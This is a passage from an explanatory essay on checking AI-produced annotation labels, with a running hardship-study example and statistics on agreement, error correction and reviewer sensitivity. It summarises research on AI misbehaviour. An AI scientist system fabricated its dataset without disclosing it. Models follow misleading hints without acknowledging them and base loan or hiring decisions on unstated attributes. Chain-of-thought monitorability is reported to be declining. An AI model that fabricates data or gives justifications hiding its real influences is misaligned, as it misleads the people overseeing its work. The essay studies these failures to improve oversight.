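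Lu and colleagues leave the question open. They say the audit trail makes it possible to investigate the gap, because the tool saved a quotation for each mention, but they don't report that anyone read the quotations. Each run had only about 100, so reading them at a minute each would have taken less than two hours. This might not have settled everything, since the published codebook listed the topics without full definitions, which the team had to reconstruct from a dissertation.

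Agreement between a model and a person is better evidence of accuracy, provided that the person worked independently. In *DyMT-ESB*, annotators later reviewed the disputed cases with the model's labels and rationales visible. Agreement rose from 79 to 97 per cent and kappa from 0.31 to 0.91. The paper cautions against treating the later figures as independent agreement, because the annotators may have noticed their own mistakes or deferred to the model. In the extreme case of R.K.'s review, kappa between the model's labels and the approved labels would be exactly 1, because R.K. changed nothing.

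Agreement between people shows how clear the question is. If two careful coders often disagree about whether a sister's poverty counts, the team needs a better definition before it can call the model wrong. In *SciIntBench* (Meguimtsop, Pacheco and Acuna, 2026), where models and people judged whether chatbots had refused to help with research misconduct, agreement was high. Kappa was 0.942 between the two models, 0.857 and 0.868 between each model and the human consensus, and 0.852 to 0.894 between pairs of people. The models therefore agreed with people about as well as people agreed with each other.

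*Rating the Raters* (2026) had people and nine language models rate online comments on ten scales related to hate speech. It measured agreement within each group with Krippendorff's alpha, which, like kappa, corrects for chance. The models agreed with each other more closely than the people did on nine of the ten scales. For whether a comment was hate speech, alpha was 0.861 for the models and 0.662 for the people. Models may agree because they apply a definition consistently or because they share a systematic error, and a team that replaces its human coder with a second model cannot tell which.

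### Errors that cluster

The hardship team may want to compare groups as well as count cases. Suppose half the segments come from villages and half from towns, and 10 per cent of each involve hardship. Suppose also that all 200 of the model's false alarms are in village segments, because villagers talk more about their extended families, and all 200 misses are in town segments, because people there describe money troubles more indirectly.

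| | Segments | True cases | Model's count | Model's rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Villages | 5,000 | 500 | 700 | 14% |
| Towns | 5,000 | 500 | 300 | 6% |
| Total | 10,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 10% |

The team would report that hardship is more than twice as common in villages, when there is no difference. Agreement is still 96 per cent and kappa 0.78. Errors spread evenly across the groups distort the comparison less. If the model missed a fifth of true cases in every group and raised false alarms at the same rate in each, the team would find no difference in this example, and would measure a real difference of 10 percentage points as about 8.

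Ashwin, Chhabra and Rao (2023), in *Using Large Language Models for Qualitative Analysis can Introduce Serious Bias*, found clustering of this kind in interviews with Rohingya refugees and their Bangladeshi hosts about their hopes for their children. Trained sociologists had coded 789 of the interviews. ChatGPT's labels matched theirs 90.9 per cent of the time, but many codes were rare, so a coder who always answered no would often have been right too. For many codes, ChatGPT's errors varied with characteristics such as refugee status, sex or education. In the sociologists' labels, refugees were more likely than hosts to express low educational ambitions for their children. This difference disappeared in ChatGPT's labels, which also suggested that parents had low ambitions more often for sons, a pattern the sociologists' labels did not support.

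The models in that study are now several generations old, but Ashwin and colleagues reach the same conclusion in the journal version, published in 2025. In *Benchmark Illusion*, Yang and Wang (2026) show why better accuracy need not solve the problem. They simulated 10,000 medical records to test whether a new drug caused a side effect, and set the true effect at 1.0. An annotator who mislabelled 15 per cent of records at random produced an estimate of 0.62. A second annotator was right 93.6 per cent of the time, but missed a quarter of the side effects among patients on the new drug and only 1 per cent among the others. This produced an estimate of 0.37, which made the drug look safer than the less accurate annotator's estimate did. A third annotator, with almost the same accuracy as the second but the opposite pattern of errors, produced an estimate of 1.43.

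Yang and Wang also reanalysed a trial of a reading programme in which human raters had scored pupils' essays. They replaced the raters with each of eight language models. Every model's scores showed that the programme worked, but the estimated benefit ranged from 0.19 to 0.35, compared with 0.44 from the human scores. The model whose scores correlated best with the raters' did not give the estimate closest to theirs. In a second reanalysis, of Russian television news, two of the eight models reversed the direction of the original finding. An agreement statistic would have given some warning here, because pairs of annotators disagreed on 29 to 66 per cent of the items. The original labels came from crowd workers, so a model that differed from them was not always wrong.

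Errors don't always cluster by group. *Multi-Perspective LLM Annotations for Valid Analyses in Subjective Tasks* (2026) tested whether models disagreed more with some demographic groups of human raters than with others. None of 21 tests on three datasets was significant after correction for the number of tests. The largest gap was by ethnicity, with an error rate of 0.38 for Black raters and 0.23 to 0.30 for other groups. However, the study compared groups of raters, and the hardship team would need to test on its own data whether errors cluster by group among the people interviewed.

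The largest study of the consequences is *Large Language Model Hacking* (Baumann, Röttger and colleagues, 2025). It repeated 37 annotation tasks from published social science with 18 models and tested 2,361 hypotheses, such as whether one party's manifestos contain more right-wing economic positions than another's. Even the best models' labels led to a different conclusion from the human labels in about 31 per cent of cases, on a measure that gives equal weight to false findings and to missed or reversed ones. The error rate was highest for results near the threshold of statistical significance, where changing a few labels can change the conclusion. The best model tested was GPT-4o, so current models may do better.

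Baumann and colleagues found no significant correlation between how well human annotators agreed on a task and how often a model's labels led to a wrong conclusion. The hardship team therefore could not assume that the model's labels are safe to analyse just because two human coders agreed closely.

### Correcting a result with a random sample

A team can correct a biased comparison without finding every wrong row. *Beyond Hard Labels* (2026) describes two methods, prediction-powered inference and design-based supervised learning, which combine a model's labels for all the data with human labels for a smaller sample. For a simple percentage, the idea is

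corrected rate = model's rate in all rows + average of (human label − model label) in the sample

where yes counts as 1 and no as 0. Suppose a colleague labels 500 random segments from villages and 500 from towns. On average the village sample will contain 20 false alarms, so the team subtracts 4 percentage points from 14 and gets 10. The town sample will contain 20 misses, so the team adds 4 points to 6 and also gets 10. The false difference disappears, after about 17 hours of reading instead of 167.

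Each corrected rate has a margin of error of about 1.7 percentage points. If the team used only the 500 human labels in each group, the margin would be about 2.6 points, so the model's labels still add some precision. *Beyond Hard Labels* reports that the estimates can become more precise if researchers keep the probability the model gave to each possible label instead of only the most likely label. The hardship team therefore has a reason to record these probabilities in its log.

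The sample has to be random, or the team has to know each row's chance of selection. A colleague who picked rows that looked suspicious would overestimate the error rate. The human labels also have to come from real scrutiny. If R.K. labelled the sample by accepting the model's answers, the average difference would be zero and the "corrected" rates would still be 14 and 6 per cent. The team can prevent this by hiding the model's label and justification from whoever codes the sample.

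Researchers disagree about how much the corrections achieve. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) says that expert labels for 5 to 10 per cent of a corpus are typically enough. That would be 500 to 1,000 segments for the hardship team, but a corpus a tenth of the size would have only 50 to 100, which would leave a wide margin of error. Baumann and colleagues found that analyses which mixed human and model labels without correction reported a non-existent effect in 30 to 38 per cent of cases. One correction method brought this down to the intended 5 per cent with as few as 100 human labels. But the corrections also missed real effects more often than the uncorrected mixture did, by up to 60 percentage points. On average, using 1,000 human labels and no model labels worked best, though about 20 per cent of conclusions were still wrong.

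The model in the hardship example is right 96 per cent of the time, but results were much worse for many of the other models and tasks in that study. Ashwin and colleagues suggest also using the human labels to train a small model. Theirs reached 96.9 per cent accuracy on the refugee interviews, and its errors were related to the interviewees' characteristics for only one of 19 codes.

All these methods correct the overall result but not the individual rows. Row 4,217 is still wrongly labelled as showing that the speaker went without, and most of the other wrong yes labels remain too. This doesn't matter if the team publishes only percentages, but if the labels determined who received a hardship payment, an accurate overall rate would not help the people the model had missed.

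### Reviewing some rows and not others

Statistics can thus justify leaving most rows unread when nobody will act on any single row. The colleague found 40 errors in 1,000 random segments, so the team can be 95 per cent confident that between about 280 and 520 of the 10,000 labels are wrong, and can decide whether that is acceptable for its purpose. If five hours spent checking 300 random segments had turned up no errors, the team could have been equally confident that fewer than 1 per cent of all labels were wrong. It could then report that someone had checked 300 rows, which is more informative than R.K.'s initials on all 10,000. The estimate applies only to the data the sample came from. *Self-reflection in Automated Qualitative Coding* (2026) warns that good performance on a test set does not guarantee reliable labels on a new collection of texts.

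The same figures show where a reviewer's time would be best spent.

| Rows to check | Number | Wrong labels | Minutes of checking per wrong label |
|---|---|---|---|
| All rows | 10,000 | 400 | 25 |
| Model said no | 9,000 | 200 | 45 |
| Model said yes | 1,000 | 200 | 5 |
| The two runs disagree | 90 | 45 | 2 |

If R.K. notices four out of five errors, checking a yes label is worthwhile once a missed error would take up more than about 6 minutes of R.K.'s time, compared with 31 minutes for a row chosen at random. The 90 rows on which the runs disagree are an even better place to start, and a pipeline could automatically send them to a reviewer. But a reviewer who expects many errors in those rows may also reject more correct labels.

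Checking only the rows labelled yes can make the total less accurate. If R.K. read all 1,000 yes labels and corrected the 200 wrong ones, the count would fall to 800, while the 200 missed cases would still be labelled no. This would halve the number of wrong labels, but a count that had been exactly right would now be 20 per cent too low. To avoid this, the team also needs to check a random sample of the no labels, estimate how many cases the model missed, and add that estimate to the count.

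## What recorded justifications show about how a decision was made

The model wrote a reason for every label in the hardship study, and R.K. can read a reason much faster than the segment it refers to. If R.K. could tell from the reasons which labels were wrong, reading them instead of the segments would save most of the work, so it matters how the model came to write them.

### Persuasive and faithful justifications

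A justification is persuasive if a reader finds it a good reason for the decision, and faithful if it describes what produced the decision. The justification in row 4,217 is persuasive, because unpaid rent and children eating elsewhere sound like hardship. It is also faithful if those two facts led the model to answer "yes". But the model might have answered "yes" to any segment that contained the word "rent" and then written the same reason, and the row would look identical.

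The team could find out by deleting the rent and the boys' meals from the segment and running the prompt again. If the label stayed "yes", something missing from the justification would have been enough to produce it. If the label changed to "no", the two facts mattered, though something else may have mattered too.

Faithfulness also differs from accuracy about the source. If the model had written "the speaker could not pay her rent", that could be a faithful report of the misreading that led to the wrong label. To correct the row, R.K. needs to know what the segment contains. Faithfulness matters more to a colleague who wants to use the reasons to find out why labels go wrong.

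The way models write explanations is a reason to doubt them. The position paper *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) points out that a model generates its explanation by the same process as its prediction, without access to information about how it made the prediction. It may also produce coherent but misleading reasons because of bias or a tendency to please the user. A language model writes a few characters at a time, and each piece depends only on the text before it. The raw output in row 4,217 begins with "Yes", so the reason that follows cannot have contributed to that answer. Asking for the reason first would allow it to affect the label, but other things could still affect the label too.

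### Tests with misleading hints

Many recent models, known as reasoning models, write a long chain of thought before they answer. Researchers test whether this text is faithful by adding an influence to the question and checking whether the model mentions it.

Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, gave 498 multiple-choice questions on academic subjects to 12 reasoning models that anyone can download. Each model answered every question first without hints, then with hints that pointed to a wrong answer. One hint attributed the answer to a Stanford professor, another to the model itself in an earlier conversation, and a third to an answer key obtained without authorisation. When a model switched to the hinted answer, the hint was probably the cause, and Young checked whether the chain of thought acknowledged the hint.

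In 10,276 such cases, the models acknowledged the hint 69.7 per cent of the time. The rate ranged from 39.7 per cent for the worst model to 89.9 per cent for the best, and larger models were not reliably better. The rate also depended on the hint, at 79.4 per cent for the unauthorised answer key, 53.9 per cent for the professor and 35.5 per cent for the model's own supposed earlier answer. A research team might put something like the last two hints in a prompt. If the hardship team told the model what result they expected, or showed it the label from an earlier run, the justification might well not mention this.

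These percentages depend heavily on how researchers measure acknowledgement. Young's main figures come from a language model that judged each chain of thought. A second method, which combined a search for key phrases with a panel of three other models, put the overall rate at 82.6 per cent. For the professor hints, it gave 97.3 per cent, compared with 53.9 per cent in the main figures. An earlier experiment by Chen and colleagues, which Young's study extends, found rates of 25 per cent for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39 per cent for DeepSeek-R1. Young measured 74.8 per cent for DeepSeek-R1, and suggests that more explicit hints, changes to the model and a broader definition of acknowledgement explain the difference. Both experiments found that models often leave out an influence, but the hardship team could not apply either experiment's rates to its own log.

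What a record shows depends heavily on which part of the output the pipeline saves. In the companion study *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, Young (2026) searched 10,506 cases for words related to the hint, checking the chain of thought and the final answer shown to the user separately.

| Where words related to the hint appeared | Share of cases |
|---|---|
| Chain of thought and final answer | 32.4% |
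| Chain of thought only | 55.4% |
| Final answer only | 0.5% |
| Neither | 11.8% |

GPT-OSS-120B followed the hint in 819 cases. A word related to the hint appeared in its chain of thought in 93 per cent of those cases, but never in its final answer. A word search is a crude test, because it misses paraphrases and can count words such as "source" or "pattern" when they have nothing to do with the hint, but the gap is still large enough to matter for the design of a log. The hardship team's log records the final answer but not the chain of thought, so a reviewer who suspected an outside influence would have only the less informative of the two to check.

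*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) disputes what these tests show. It argues that a chain of thought can be faithful without mentioning the hint, and warns that a text can mention a hint that had no influence. Someone who hears a friend's answer and then works out an argument for it may write down only the argument. The argument may be what convinced them, even though the account is incomplete. This is a good objection to calling every omission a false explanation, but a reviewer still wouldn't learn about the friend. The tests also used exam questions and hints that were always wrong, which is quite different from coding an interview.

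### One set of finances, two justifications

Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, studied decisions closer to those that organisations automate. They asked seven models to choose candidates for job interviews, approve loans and admit students. They used a language model to produce pairs of files that differed, as far as possible, only in the attribute being tested. They reported an attribute as an unmentioned influence if it shifted decisions by more than chance could explain and the models cited it as a reason in no more than 30 per cent of the pairs where the decision changed.

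In one pair, two loan applications had identical finances, but one mentioned the applicant's religion. Claude Sonnet 4 rejected one and approved the other. It justified the rejection by treating the debt-to-income ratio as insurmountable, and the approval by arguing that the applicant's creditworthiness outweighed the same ratio. Neither response cited religion. Across 2,500 applications, the model approved applicants from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often, and it cited religion in 12.4 per cent of the pairs where the decisions differed.

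The other effects were of similar size, mostly between 2 and 6 percentage points, and every model had at least one. Five of the seven models slightly favoured women in hiring without giving sex as a reason. Arcuschin and colleagues tested the method by instructing a model to favour certain attributes. The method detected 85 per cent of the preferences the model was told to hide, and correctly ignored all those the model stated openly. They caution that a generated pair may differ in more than the intended attribute, and that an unmentioned influence can be legitimate.

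A loan officer who reviewed either application alone would find that the justification quoted the right ratio. Even a careful comparison with the file would not reveal the influence of religion, because the finances could support either outcome. The officer would have to compare the two applications to see it. The hardship team could run a similar test by swapping the names of villages and towns in 500 segments and counting how many labels changed. R.K. would have to read only the segments whose labels changed, which would take little time.

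A pipeline can also look for influences without asking the model to name them. In *Visible Reasoning*, Anbalagan, Nie and colleagues (2026) built a tool for AI systems that draw on several data sources. It ranks the sources mainly by how closely their text resembles the answer and the steps that led to it. In a demonstration with a fictional student, an AI career adviser recommended becoming a policy analyst, and the tool ranked the student's social media profile first. When the researchers removed the profile and ran the system again, it recommended becoming a data scientist.

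They also found more generally that removing the top-ranked source changed the answer more than removing a low-ranked one. They warn that the scores measure resemblance, not cause, so the evidence of influence comes from the removal. In a separate evaluation with 50 people, 92 per cent found the ranking helpful for understanding and trusting the system's recommendation. This result reflects how people received the ranking, and they might have found a wrong one just as helpful.

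### Justifications that experts rate highly

Evaluations of analysis pipelines often rely on such opinions. Jeldtoft and Yousef asked two researchers to rate the codes and justifications for five segments of their Danish interviews on a five-point scale. The raters did not know which came from a small model with 7 billion parameters and which came from three human annotators. The model's justifications averaged 3.80 and the humans' averaged 2.73.

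The raters judged the "clarity and adequacy" of the reasoning. They could tell whether a justification made sense and suited the excerpt, but not what had led the model to choose the code. Jeldtoft and Yousef did not alter any segment to see whether the code changed. A model that chose codes by matching keywords and then wrote elegant reasons for them could have earned the same score. The human scores have the same limitation, because an annotator with a sound reason may write it down carelessly. The sample was also tiny, since the model had assigned only six codes to the five segments and the comparison used 28 ratings.

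An example published with the workflow shows why even a clear justification needs to be checked against its source. A former brewery worker recalls her wages, says she was happy and had "a good life", and mentions getting an apartment. The model assigned the code "positive life experience" and justified it partly by referring to "a happy family". The code is reasonable, but the printed excerpt does not mention a happy family. A reader who saw only the justification would have no reason to doubt that detail. Jeldtoft and Yousef attribute the workflow's auditability to its overall structure, including the links back to the interviews, rather than to the model's transparency. With those links, a reader can check whether the worker mentioned a happy family.

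Similar ratings appear in *An Auditable Pipeline for Fuzzy Full-Text Screening in Systematic Reviews* (2025), which describes a system that highlights passages in scientific papers and explains whether they meet the criteria for a review. Three experts rated 99 per cent of its explanations for included passages as clear or highly clear. The average time to review a paper fell from 20 minutes to less than one. Nobody can read a full paper in that time, so the experts must have relied on the system to find the right passages. Their clarity ratings apply only to what it highlighted, so we can't tell from them whether it overlooked something important.

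### Evidence found after the decision

A pipeline can support its justifications with quotations, which a reviewer can look up. *Auditing GenAI reasoning in qualitative analysis* (Baidwan, 2026) examined how NotebookLM, a Google tool that answers questions about uploaded documents, selects quotations. Baidwan gave it eight interview transcripts about teaching and 12 prompts in sequence, then logged 20 analytic decisions, recording what led to each one and what followed from it.

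NotebookLM retrieved supporting excerpts after it had produced the codes. Baidwan calls this a "provenance gap", because the excerpts matched the codes but did not show that the codes came from them. The tool also coded ambiguous passages without flagging them. It coded one passage as "philosophical motivation" although "institutional critique" would have fitted too, and it flagged that there were alternatives only when Baidwan asked it to reconsider. When Baidwan supplied explicit coding criteria, the tool began to leave some excerpts uncoded and give reasons, but it still did not flag ambiguities that it had resolved. It also produced what looked like a formal audit report, but every confidence rating was "High" and no claim had a stable reference to a place in the transcripts.

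This was a small undergraduate project on a single tool, and the order in which a program displays codes and quotations does not reveal everything that happened inside the program. Baidwan concludes that such outputs can appear to provide methodological accountability without doing so. The result is best read as evidence that this can happen, since 20 decisions are too few to estimate how often.

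If a quotation retrieved afterwards is genuine and complete, R.K. can still use it to judge the label, however the model chose that label. But a tool that searches for text supporting "hardship: yes" could return the unpaid rent from row 4,217 and leave out the sister.

### A log that supports the result but misreads the source

In *ProReviewer*, Fang, Feng and Gurevych (2026) measured how often this kind of problem occurs. ProReviewer is an AI system that reviews machine-learning papers. As it reads, it logs the paper's claims, its own open questions and its findings. Every strength or weakness in the final review must cite log entries, and the software rejects any point that cites no entry or cites one that does not exist.

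Two people audited 120 points from reviews of 30 papers and the 172 log entries those points cited. They checked whether the entries supported each point and were faithful to the paper. Faithful here means that an entry matches the paper, not that it reflects the model's reasons.

| Check | Share that passed |
|---|---|
| Review points supported by the entries they cited | 98.3% |
| Cited entries faithful to the paper | 87.2% |
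| Review points that passed both checks | 84.2% |

The log supported 118 of the 120 points, but only 101 of them also rested on entries that matched the paper. Someone who compared the review with the log would have caught two of the 19 faulty points, but would have had to check the paper to find the other 17.

Some of the faulty entries contained numbers from the wrong row or column of a table, most often a table with complicated headings. Others recorded a number correctly but added an explanation that was not in the paper. Entries that the system had revised several times were especially likely to be wrong. A reviewer without time to check everything could therefore start with entries that draw on complicated tables and those revised several times.

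The log also contained information that the final review lacked. In another test, Fang and colleagues ran ProReviewer on 115 papers that each contained one planted logical error. Its reviews mentioned 27 per cent of the errors, compared with 21 per cent for the best competing system. ProReviewer had recorded some of the other errors in its log but left them out of its reviews, so an editor who read the log would have found them.

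### What logs reveal about automated research

The best evidence in favour of detailed logs comes from *The More You Automate, the Less You See* (Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah, 2025), which examined two AI scientist systems, programs that design and run experiments and then write a paper about them. In one experiment, a system called Agent Laboratory made up its own data instead of using the dataset the researchers had supplied. Its log gave faster training or prototyping as the reason, but the paper it wrote did not disclose the substitution. The reported accuracy of 66 per cent did not look suspicious either, because the best possible score on the real data was about 70 per cent. Someone who read only the paper would probably not have discovered that the data was made up.

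Luo and colleagues then tested whether logs help detect four kinds of flaw: a poor choice of test problems, the use of test data in training, misleading measures of success, and reporting only the best of many results. For each flaw, they assembled 200 research projects, half of which had it. They used a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, to check for the flaw from either the paper alone or the paper, logs and code.

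| | Paper alone | Paper, logs and code |
|---|---|---|
| Overall accuracy | 51.4% | 74.0% |
| Flawed projects detected | 47.0% | 78.3% |
| Sound projects wrongly flagged | 44.3% | 30.0% |

The model did about as well as chance when it had only the paper. Adding the logs and code made it much more accurate, and the improvement was statistically significant for all four flaws. The experiment does not separate the effect of the logs from that of the code.

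The result shows that the records contained useful information, but not that people would find it. The reader was a language model that had been told what to look for, and it worked through every project. Some flaws were also easier to trace than they might be in practice. For instance, the two systems rarely or never misused test data on their own, so the researchers inserted this flaw into the code and altered the logs to match. This kind of check would miss a flaw that leaves no trace in a log.

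False alarms would be a greater problem if flaws were rare. Suppose 100 projects in 1,000 were flawed. At the rates in the table, the model would correctly flag 78 of them and wrongly flag 270 sound ones, so more than three-quarters of its alarms would be false. Someone would have to examine all 348 projects to tell which were flawed.

These logs were more informative than a column of justifications because they also recorded what the programs did. The code shows which data a program loaded, and the stored results show how many experiments it ran. The pipeline in the hardship study likewise records the prompt, the segment and the time automatically, while the model writes the justification. A reviewer has good reason to trust those three fields more than the justification.

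A model's own account of its reasoning can still help expose misbehaviour. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) reports that monitoring the chain of thought can be far more effective than monitoring actions and outputs alone. This is compatible with the hint tests, since a text that omits some influences may reveal others. But this advantage may not last. The Stack, in *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*, quotes OpenAI's finding that the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is substantially harder to monitor than that of earlier models. Teams that rely on recorded reasoning would need to retest it whenever they change models.

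### Using a justification to check a label

R.K. can use the justifications to decide which segments to read. The one in row 4,217, for example, leaves out whose rent went unpaid. Suppose 150 of the 1,000 "yes" justifications have a similar gap, and 100 of those 150 labels are wrong. Reading all 1,000 justifications at six seconds each would take 100 minutes, and checking the 150 segments would take another 150. That is two and a half minutes for each wrong label found, compared with five if R.K. checked every "yes" segment. This would work even if the justifications were unfaithful, as long as the gaps helped to predict errors.

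The justifications for the other 100 wrong "yes" labels would have no obvious gap. One might read "The speaker's household could not pay the rent", which answers the question in the prompt exactly but misreports the interview. It would be more persuasive than the justification in row 4,217, and R.K. could find the mistake only by reading the segment.

Justifications for "no" labels are even harder to assess on their own. A typical one might be "The speaker does not mention any lack of money", which gives R.K. no quotation or event to look up. If the model missed an indirect remark about skipping meals, its justification will omit it too. The 200 cases of hardship that the model missed are all in rows labelled "no", so R.K. would have to read the whole segment in each row to find them.

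Even with the source at hand, people can disagree about whether it supports a justification. In *A Systematic Evaluation of Large Language Models for PTSD Severity Estimation* (2026), three trained graduate students checked 359 claims in a model's explanations against transcripts of 50 patients. Agreement was only moderate on whether the patient's words supported a claim (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.424) and higher on whether the model had drawn a correct inference (0.575). Agreement was close to chance on a pilot question about whether the model had judged the severity of symptoms correctly, and the researchers dropped that question from the analysis.

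Two people who read row 4,217 would probably agree on whose rent went unpaid, which is an easier question than how severe a patient's symptoms are. For claims that require more interpretation, the hardship team could have two people check the same segments independently and record where they disagree. With a single reviewer, even a careful one, the record would not show those disagreements.

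## Experiments on whether reviewers catch errors

Experimenters usually test whether reviewers notice mistakes by planting errors among real cases. The hardship team could take 100 segments to which two colleagues independently gave the same label, give 50 the wrong label, scatter all 100 through the log and see which R.K. rejects. Each wrong label would need a justification that supports it, as in row 4,217, because otherwise R.K. could spot the mismatch without reading the segment.

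The result would apply only to errors like the seeded ones. If the team planted obvious mistakes, R.K. might catch all 50 and still approve row 4,217.

### Catching errors and rejecting correct work

The 50 correctly labelled segments matter too, because a reviewer who rejected everything would catch every error. Psychologists therefore record two shares: H, the share of errors the reviewer rejects, and F, the share of correct work the reviewer rejects. Signal detection theory combines them into two measures:

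d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

The function z converts a share into a distance from the middle of a bell curve, in standard deviations. A share of 50 per cent gives 0, 84 per cent gives about 1, and 16 per cent gives about −1. Sensitivity, d′, is how well the reviewer tells wrong work from correct work. It is 0 if the reviewer rejects both equally often. The criterion, c, is how much evidence of a problem the reviewer wants before rejecting work. A reviewer with a high c accepts most work, and one with a negative c rejects readily.

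Suppose a manager warns R.K. that the model makes a lot of mistakes, and R.K. starts to reject more labels.

| | H | F | d′ | c | Wrong labels caught (of 400) | Correct labels rejected (of 9,600) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the warning | 0.60 | 0.10 | 1.53 | 0.51 | 240 | 960 |
| After the warning | 0.80 | 0.25 | 1.52 | −0.08 | 320 | 2,400 |

R.K. now catches a third more errors, but d′ has stayed near 1.5 while c has fallen from 0.51 to −0.08. This means R.K. has become more willing to reject labels but no better at telling wrong ones from correct ones. In the hardship study, rejecting a yes-or-no label means replacing it with its opposite, so every correct label R.K. rejects becomes a new error. The data contained 400 wrong labels before review, and would contain 1,120 after review without the warning and 2,480 after review with it. An experiment that reported only H would make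 the warning look like a success.

### A dangerous command among routine ones

Claude Code, a program from Anthropic that writes and runs software for its user, can show the user a command and wait for permission before running it. This is a form of active transparency. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a test of how carefully people answer these requests.

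A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid professional testers for a coding study in a specially built environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not which behaviour was being measured. Partway through each session, the text of one permission request was changed to show a clearly dangerous command. Only the text changed, so approving it did no harm. Of the testers, 143 (13.6 per cent) refused the request. The refusal rate was about 17 per cent when the request came early in a session and about 5 per cent when it came after 50 or more others.

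Anthropic also gave the same commands to auto mode, an automated check that approves or blocks actions without asking the user. Auto mode blocked 937 of them, or 89.0 per cent. The testers stopped only six commands that auto mode had let through, so using both checks would have raised the share blocked to 89.6 per cent.

Most testers therefore gave the required response without stopping the command. Some may have clicked without reading, and others may have read the command and failed to see the danger. The decline during sessions suggests inattention, since people are unlikely to forget within a session what a dangerous command looks like. But the article doesn't report whether the vendor randomised the command's position. Testers who had already answered 50 requests may have been the ones who clicked fastest from the start.

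The article also does not report how often the testers refused safe commands, so readers cannot calculate their sensitivity (d′). It would be about 0.8 if they refused 3 per cent of safe commands, and about 2.0 if they refused 0.1 per cent. Without that rate, the fall from 17 to 5 per cent could mean either that tired testers refused fewer commands of every kind or that they became worse at telling dangerous commands from safe ones.

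The artificial setting could have biased the result in either direction. The testers had none of their own files at risk, so they had less to lose by missing a danger than a developer working on a real project. But people who know they are being evaluated may take more care than usual. Anthropic also had a commercial interest in the outcome, because the article announces that auto mode will become the default and uses the poor performance of human review as a main argument for the change. An independent team would need to repeat the study, and report F as well as H, before anyone relied on the exact figures.

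In Anthropic's usage data, which come from real work, users approve 97 per cent of permission requests, though the company acknowledges that most requests are probably for safe, routine commands. By June 2026, 62 per cent of users had at some time turned off permission checks or told the program not to ask again about shell commands, which can do almost anything on a computer. A quarter of interactive sessions began with the checks off.

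Anthropic also examined sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Among those with manual approval, 6.3 per cent contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4 per cent in auto mode. A model graded the harm. The comparison was not randomised, so the two groups of sessions may have differed in other ways.

Claude Code users reject 39 per cent of the plans it shows them for approval, compared with 3 per cent of permission requests. Users see a plan while changes are still easy to make, and a single decision on it covers much of the later work. The plan also concerns what they want done, which they already have a view on. The hardship team's early decision points, such as wording the prompt, have the same features, so the figure is a reason to try placing review there.

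A higher rejection rate for plans than for commands doesn't show that people find errors in plans. A user may reject a sound plan because reading it gave them a better idea, or because they wanted to add a detail. Unsuitable plans may also be much more common than dangerous commands, in which case equally careful reviewers would reject more plans. To separate these explanations, a researcher would have to put known flaws in some plans and compare the rejection rates for flawed and sound plans.

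### Checking an answer after reading it

In the hardship study, R.K. sees the model's label before reading the segment. This order may affect what R.K. notices because of confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that supports what one already believes. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, studied this tendency in two experiments with people who knew that a model was usually right but sometimes wrong.

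In the first, 192 people answered four two-choice questions each, on contract law, evidence law, medicine and Lojban, an invented language. They recorded their own guess, questioned the language model GPT-3.5 for as long as they liked, and answered again. The model's initial answer was right on three of each person's four questions. Talking to it raised people's accuracy from 55 to 71 per cent, but they would have scored 75 per cent by accepting its initial answer every time.

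Half the participants also read arguments for both possible answers before the conversation. This did not significantly improve their overall accuracy, but in an unplanned comparison they did better than the others on questions the model got wrong.

Participants gave the right answer in 72 cases where the model's initial answer was wrong. In 20 of these, the model changed to the right answer during the conversation. In 40 others, participants drew out contradictions or pieced together the information they needed. R.K. cannot do this with a stored justification because its text is fixed.

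The second experiment gave people far more time. Over several weeks, 106 freelancers each answered 48 questions on similar subjects. They gave an initial estimate, read GPT-4's answer and reasoning, and then spent about 20 minutes researching the question online. Half also received a list of points to investigate, written by GPT-4 to help them test its answer. Those with the list were right 73 per cent of the time and those without it 74 per cent. GPT-4 was right 75 per cent of the time, so roughly 1,700 hours of research left people no more accurate than if they had agreed with every answer.

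The research also made participants more confident in GPT-4's answers, including the wrong ones. Their confidence rose less when the answer was wrong, so they learned something from the research. Recchia and colleagues suggest that people may have counted any claim they could confirm as support for the final answer. R.K. could make the same mistake with row 4,217. The segment mentions a winter, unpaid rent and children who ate elsewhere, and each detail R.K. confirms makes "hardship: yes" seem more likely to be right.

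The difficulty of the questions may explain part of the result. A separate group of ten people researched the same questions without seeing any AI answer, and they too averaged 73 per cent. Two of them, at 90 and 88 per cent, beat all 106 people in the main experiment, while two others scored 50 and 58 per cent. The group was too small to show whether seeing GPT-4's answer first did any harm. But the main experiment shows that a long check by a willing non-expert may add nothing to the accuracy of a good model.

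Paying for correct answers did not obviously help either. Later participants could earn $15 for each one, and those who worked without the list still averaged 74 per cent. This is evidence against the idea that reviewers fail mainly because they have too little incentive to catch errors, but it is weak because the later participants also had slightly different instructions. Contract law is also harder to check than row 4,217, so R.K. should gain more from reading a segment than these participants gained from searching the web.

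### Explanations and links to sources

Before language models could write fluent explanations, researchers were already testing whether explanations help people judge automated advice. *Beyond Accuracy* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) cites 2021 work by Gagan Bansal and colleagues on whether explanations help a person and an AI perform better as a team, and *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues, 2023). It concludes from this literature that explanations can help people rely on a system when they should, but can also increase confidence and overreliance without improving decisions.

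*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) tested explanations written by a language model. The 308 participants each answered eight yes-or-no style factual questions with help from a fictional AI system called Theta, which was right half the time. Some responses contained only an answer. Others added an explanatory paragraph, links to three sources, or both. Participants could open the links but not search the web.

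In the table, d′ and c come from applying the formulas to the published percentages, with a rejected wrong answer as a caught error.

| Theta's response | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67.2% | 78.2% | −0.33 | 0.61 |
| Answer and explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | −0.17 | 0.86 |
| Answer and links | 73.4% | 68.2% | 0.15 | 0.55 |
| Answer, explanation and links | 79.9% | 76.9% | 0.10 | 0.79 |

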